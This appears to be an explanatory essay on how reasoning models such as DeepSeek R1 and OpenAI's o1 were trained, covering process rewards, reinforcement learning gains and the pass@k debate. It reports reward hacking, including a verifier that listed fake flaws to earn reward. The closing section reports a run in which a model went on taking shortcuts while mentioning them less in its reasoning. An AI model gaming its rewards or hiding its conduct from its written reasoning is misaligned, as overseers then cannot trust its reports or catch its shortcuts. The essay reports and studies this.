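The model saw no human-written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it had seen plenty before then. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not include those answers on purpose.

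R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with a longer process:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered performance.
3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, filtered them, and fine-tuned on the selection together with material that did not involve reasoning, such as writing.
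4. It ran reinforcement learning again, with automatic checks for reasoning problems and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The third stage is similar to STaR's filter. In the fourth, DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well.

### Why R1 went without process rewards

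DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. It had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and human labeling is too slow to scale. Shao and colleagues had already noted that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong, despite careful annotation. DeepSeek also argued that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the rest of training.

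DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used. The method explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to decide which to pursue. Because text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess game, DeepSeek capped the search at each point, but this could leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions. Training a value model precise enough to guide the search was also difficult.

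These reports describe what went wrong in one project, without a published head-to-head comparison, and DeepSeek itself cautions that they don't show the methods cannot work. The objection about reward hacking is the most convincing because it fits the earlier evidence. Cobbe's verifier failed when used to search through a few hundred solutions, and reinforcement learning searches for high scores much harder. But the objection applies to any learned judge, including one that scores only outcomes. It is therefore an argument for automatic checks, which in 2025 were much easier to write for answers than for steps.

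R1 thus owes little to process rewards and instead builds on STaR and the practice of labelling solutions by their final answers. DeepSeek says its approach differs from STaR because it applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because STaR used worked examples only in its prompt. The two methods differ more clearly in whether they penalize wrong answers and in how much training they use.

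The question remains open for o1. Hunter Lightman, a member of OpenAI's MathGen team, worked on both the 2023 paper and o1. Giambattista Parascandolo, another o1 researcher, helped build the paper's mathematical training data, according to its acknowledgments. So people on the o1 project knew process rewards well, but they could just as easily have decided against using them. For one of o1's published scores, OpenAI used a learned function to rank 1,000 answers per problem, as a Cobbe-style verifier would. That function was separate from the model, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI rewarded o1 during training.

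### The return of step-level checking

DeepSeek soon went back to judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argued that final-answer rewards accept bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer, as STaR's filter had, and do not work for proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier on proofs graded by experts. It lists the problems it finds in a proof and scores the proof 1, 0.5 or 0. Early on, the verifier could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but listing problems that the proof didn't have, so they trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real.

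The researchers then used the verifier's grade as the main reward for training a model to write proofs, again with GRPO. About a quarter of the reward depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof. As the proofs improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new ones, although this extra work had deterred DeepSeek before. With a large amount of test-time compute, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The verifier's grade rewards reasoning, but it isn't a process reward in the strict sense, because each proof gets a single grade.

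Rewards for individual steps have also returned, often with labels from new sources. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) derives the rewards from shifts in the model's own beliefs as it reasons, and reports higher accuracy than plain GRPO with shorter chains of thought. It also beat an existing process reward model in tests at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1's size or less. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step rewards for questions that require searching for documents, with labels written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. When the researchers checked 50 of its runs by hand, they agreed with 84% of the step labels. These labels are much cheaper than PRM800K's and about as reliable, if the estimate that 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong is right.

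*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned judge of steps makes rewards opaque and open to gaming again, which automatic answer checks had prevented. It proposes having a program check each step against declared rules for the kinds of input and output each operation may have. This would meet DeepSeek's objection to learned rewards, but only for reasoning that people can break into operations with such rules. R1 reasons in ordinary prose, which has no such rules.

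## What large-scale reinforcement learning added

By early 2024, researchers had tried nearly every component of a reasoning model, but the gains were still modest. GRPO had raised the MATH score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by about five points. The far larger gains that came next are the main reason to think something new had happened.

### How large the gains were

In its announcement of o1, OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought. It also tested o1-preview, the early version that it released to the public. The first three rows give results for a single answer per problem, while the Codeforces ratings come from simulated contests that allowed 10 submissions:

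| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The gains varied by task. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o already scored 88%, and o1 scored only a few points higher. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some natural language tasks.

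OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computation used in reinforcement learning and one against the computation used on each answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. The computation axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the computation by the same factor.

Researchers had used extra test-time compute to improve accuracy before o1. Cobbe and colleagues picked the best of 100 solutions in 2021, and Lambert lists repeated random sampling among the earlier methods. But sampling 64 answers from GPT-4o and taking the most common one raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. o1 did far better with one long attempt, although OpenAI did not say how much compute that attempt used.

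*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the answer length jumped. During training, the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. In one algebra problem, it interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then went back over its steps.

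Hunter Lightman of OpenAI described a similar moment to Sequoia Capital. When he first saw a model backtrack, it had just outscored every special-purpose system his team had built for mathematics. The score and the backtracking together convinced him that the approach would work.

Longer answers are not always a sign of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of the growth in length may come from a flaw in GRPO. The algorithm divides each answer's effect on the weights by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a 1,000-token one, which favours long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the one by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer, and the model reasoned just as well.

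### What the gain was worth in compute

In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond the ratio was about 9. Other benchmarks and pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

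One of the Claude models could answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain is roughly a threefold gain from training multiplied by a threefold gain from longer thinking.

Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. They barely gained on GeoBench, which involves guessing where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points. But benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check, which suit reasoning models best.

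Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method "quite suspicious". The estimate depends on how long the model may think, and extended thinking made Claude's output 10 to 20 times longer. The method also leaves out other improvements in training, and Epoch AI had to guess which model each reasoning model was built from. The data are few and possibly contaminated. Epoch AI still suggests that the gain was plausibly larger than the one from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. The numbers are too rough to give that comparison much support, but they do show that the gain on mathematics and science tests was very large for its cost.

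### Was the ability already in the base model?

Reinforcement learning could produce a gain like this by teaching a model to solve new problems, or by making it solve reliably what it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

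If a model has a 2% chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Suppose a base model has this 2% chance on each of two problems, and training raises it to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful, even though it can solve only one of the two problems.

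Shao and colleagues saw a hint of this in early 2024, months before o1. GRPO improved their model's accuracy under majority voting but not its pass@k. They concluded that training had made correct answers the model could already produce more likely, rather than improving its fundamental capabilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea much more widely. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual problems. In the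 researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on chains written by a stronger model, has a different effect from reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

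Self-correction also seems to predate reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero did this more often, but answers containing such remarks were not necessarily more accurate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces "wait" through several stages of training and places its origin before reinforcement learning. It also mentions a report that self-checking emerged during reinforcement learning in a trillion-parameter model, but that report does not include how often the base model had done it.

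Two further results support this conclusion. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a procedure that repeatedly rewrites parts of a base model's answer, guided by the probability the model assigns to the text. The procedure requires no training and nearly matched GRPO on the kind of problems used in GRPO's training, but it used more computation per answer. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) cites work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found patterns of activity associated with reasoning inside base models and concluded that later training teaches a model when to use them.

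### The evidence for new abilities

*ProRL* (2025) argues the opposite, that longer training on more varied subjects expanded the range of problems its 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also reports higher pass@k on programming problems after reinforcement learning, for k from 8 to 64, in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, measured both again, along with two similar models. Each made 128 attempts at 1,060 competition problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The generous limit matters because in an earlier test with about 8,000 tokens, the smaller starting model had run out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, which made the trained models look better by comparison. This is how far each trained model was ahead of its starting model, in percentage points:

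| Trained model | Parameters | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

ProRL fell behind its starting model on these problems, though its developers' claim covered more than competition mathematics. AceReason-Nemotron stayed ahead of its own starting model throughout. All four models had started from models distilled from R1, so they had already learned to write long chains of thought before this round of reinforcement learning.

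Yang also looked at which problems the trained models could no longer solve. ProRL's starting model had solved two of the AIME problems equally often, each in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Only 33 of the 1,060 problems had become unsolvable in this way, and they accounted for the whole deficit at k = 128. On these problems the model usually kept giving the same wrong answer. Many other hard problems became several times easier for it.

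The crossovers that Yue and colleagues reported are less certain than they look in the graphs. Yang retested four of their model pairs and found no statistically significant crossover after correcting for multiple comparisons, although 1,000 problems are too few to rule one out. Yang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with GRPO in four slightly different ways and sampled up to 4,096 answers to each of the hardest of 3,000 problems. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at the end, though only one of these crossovers was statistically significant. A version fine-tuned on written solutions finished 24 problems ahead of the base model.

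A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost 1, so more practice on it can hardly raise that figure but can make the model's answers less varied. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, penalising the wrong answers, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

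This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add something, but the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems on very rare attempts. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. No finite number of samples can rule out a small chance of success.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pre-trained model raised pass@32, while the same training after supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered it. However, 32 samples may be too few to show a crossover, since Yang's GRPO models stayed ahead until about 200 samples.

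The gains are clearer when a teacher helps. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained the model on a teacher's solutions, and then applied GRPO. They did this three times with each of five models. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation, since the teacher supplied the missing reasoning.

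At the scales tested, reinforcement learning has mostly made existing abilities more reliable, with some additions and some losses. It is uncertain how far this applies to R1 or o1. Yang's GRPO runs lasted 100 updates on a small model, while R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters and was trained for 10,400 steps. None of these studies compares R1-Zero with its own base model at large k.

### Why reliability matters

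Making a rare success reliable can matter as much in practice as creating a new ability. Someone who asks a model a question usually has no answer key, so a correct answer among 100 wrong ones is of little use to them. Pass@k would count that as a success even if the user couldn't tell which answer was correct.

Reliability also compounds over long chains. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this obstacle a "Multiplicative Barrier". Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model may have learned no new kind of step, yet the ability would almost certainly look new in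 a test with 256 samples. The paper argues that this is a genuinely new capability even if the model has gained no new knowledge.

This makes the distinction between sharpening existing abilities and learning new ones less clear than the dispute implies. It also explains how reinforcement learning can produce a large practical gain even when the base model already had the component skills. By late 2026, AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, which shows how far their ability has grown but not which stage of training produced it.

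### Training pressure on the chain itself

R1-Zero's reward ignored the content of its reasoning. Rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought may change what it discloses without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

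*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from the model's safety card. Over the run, language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of them in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.
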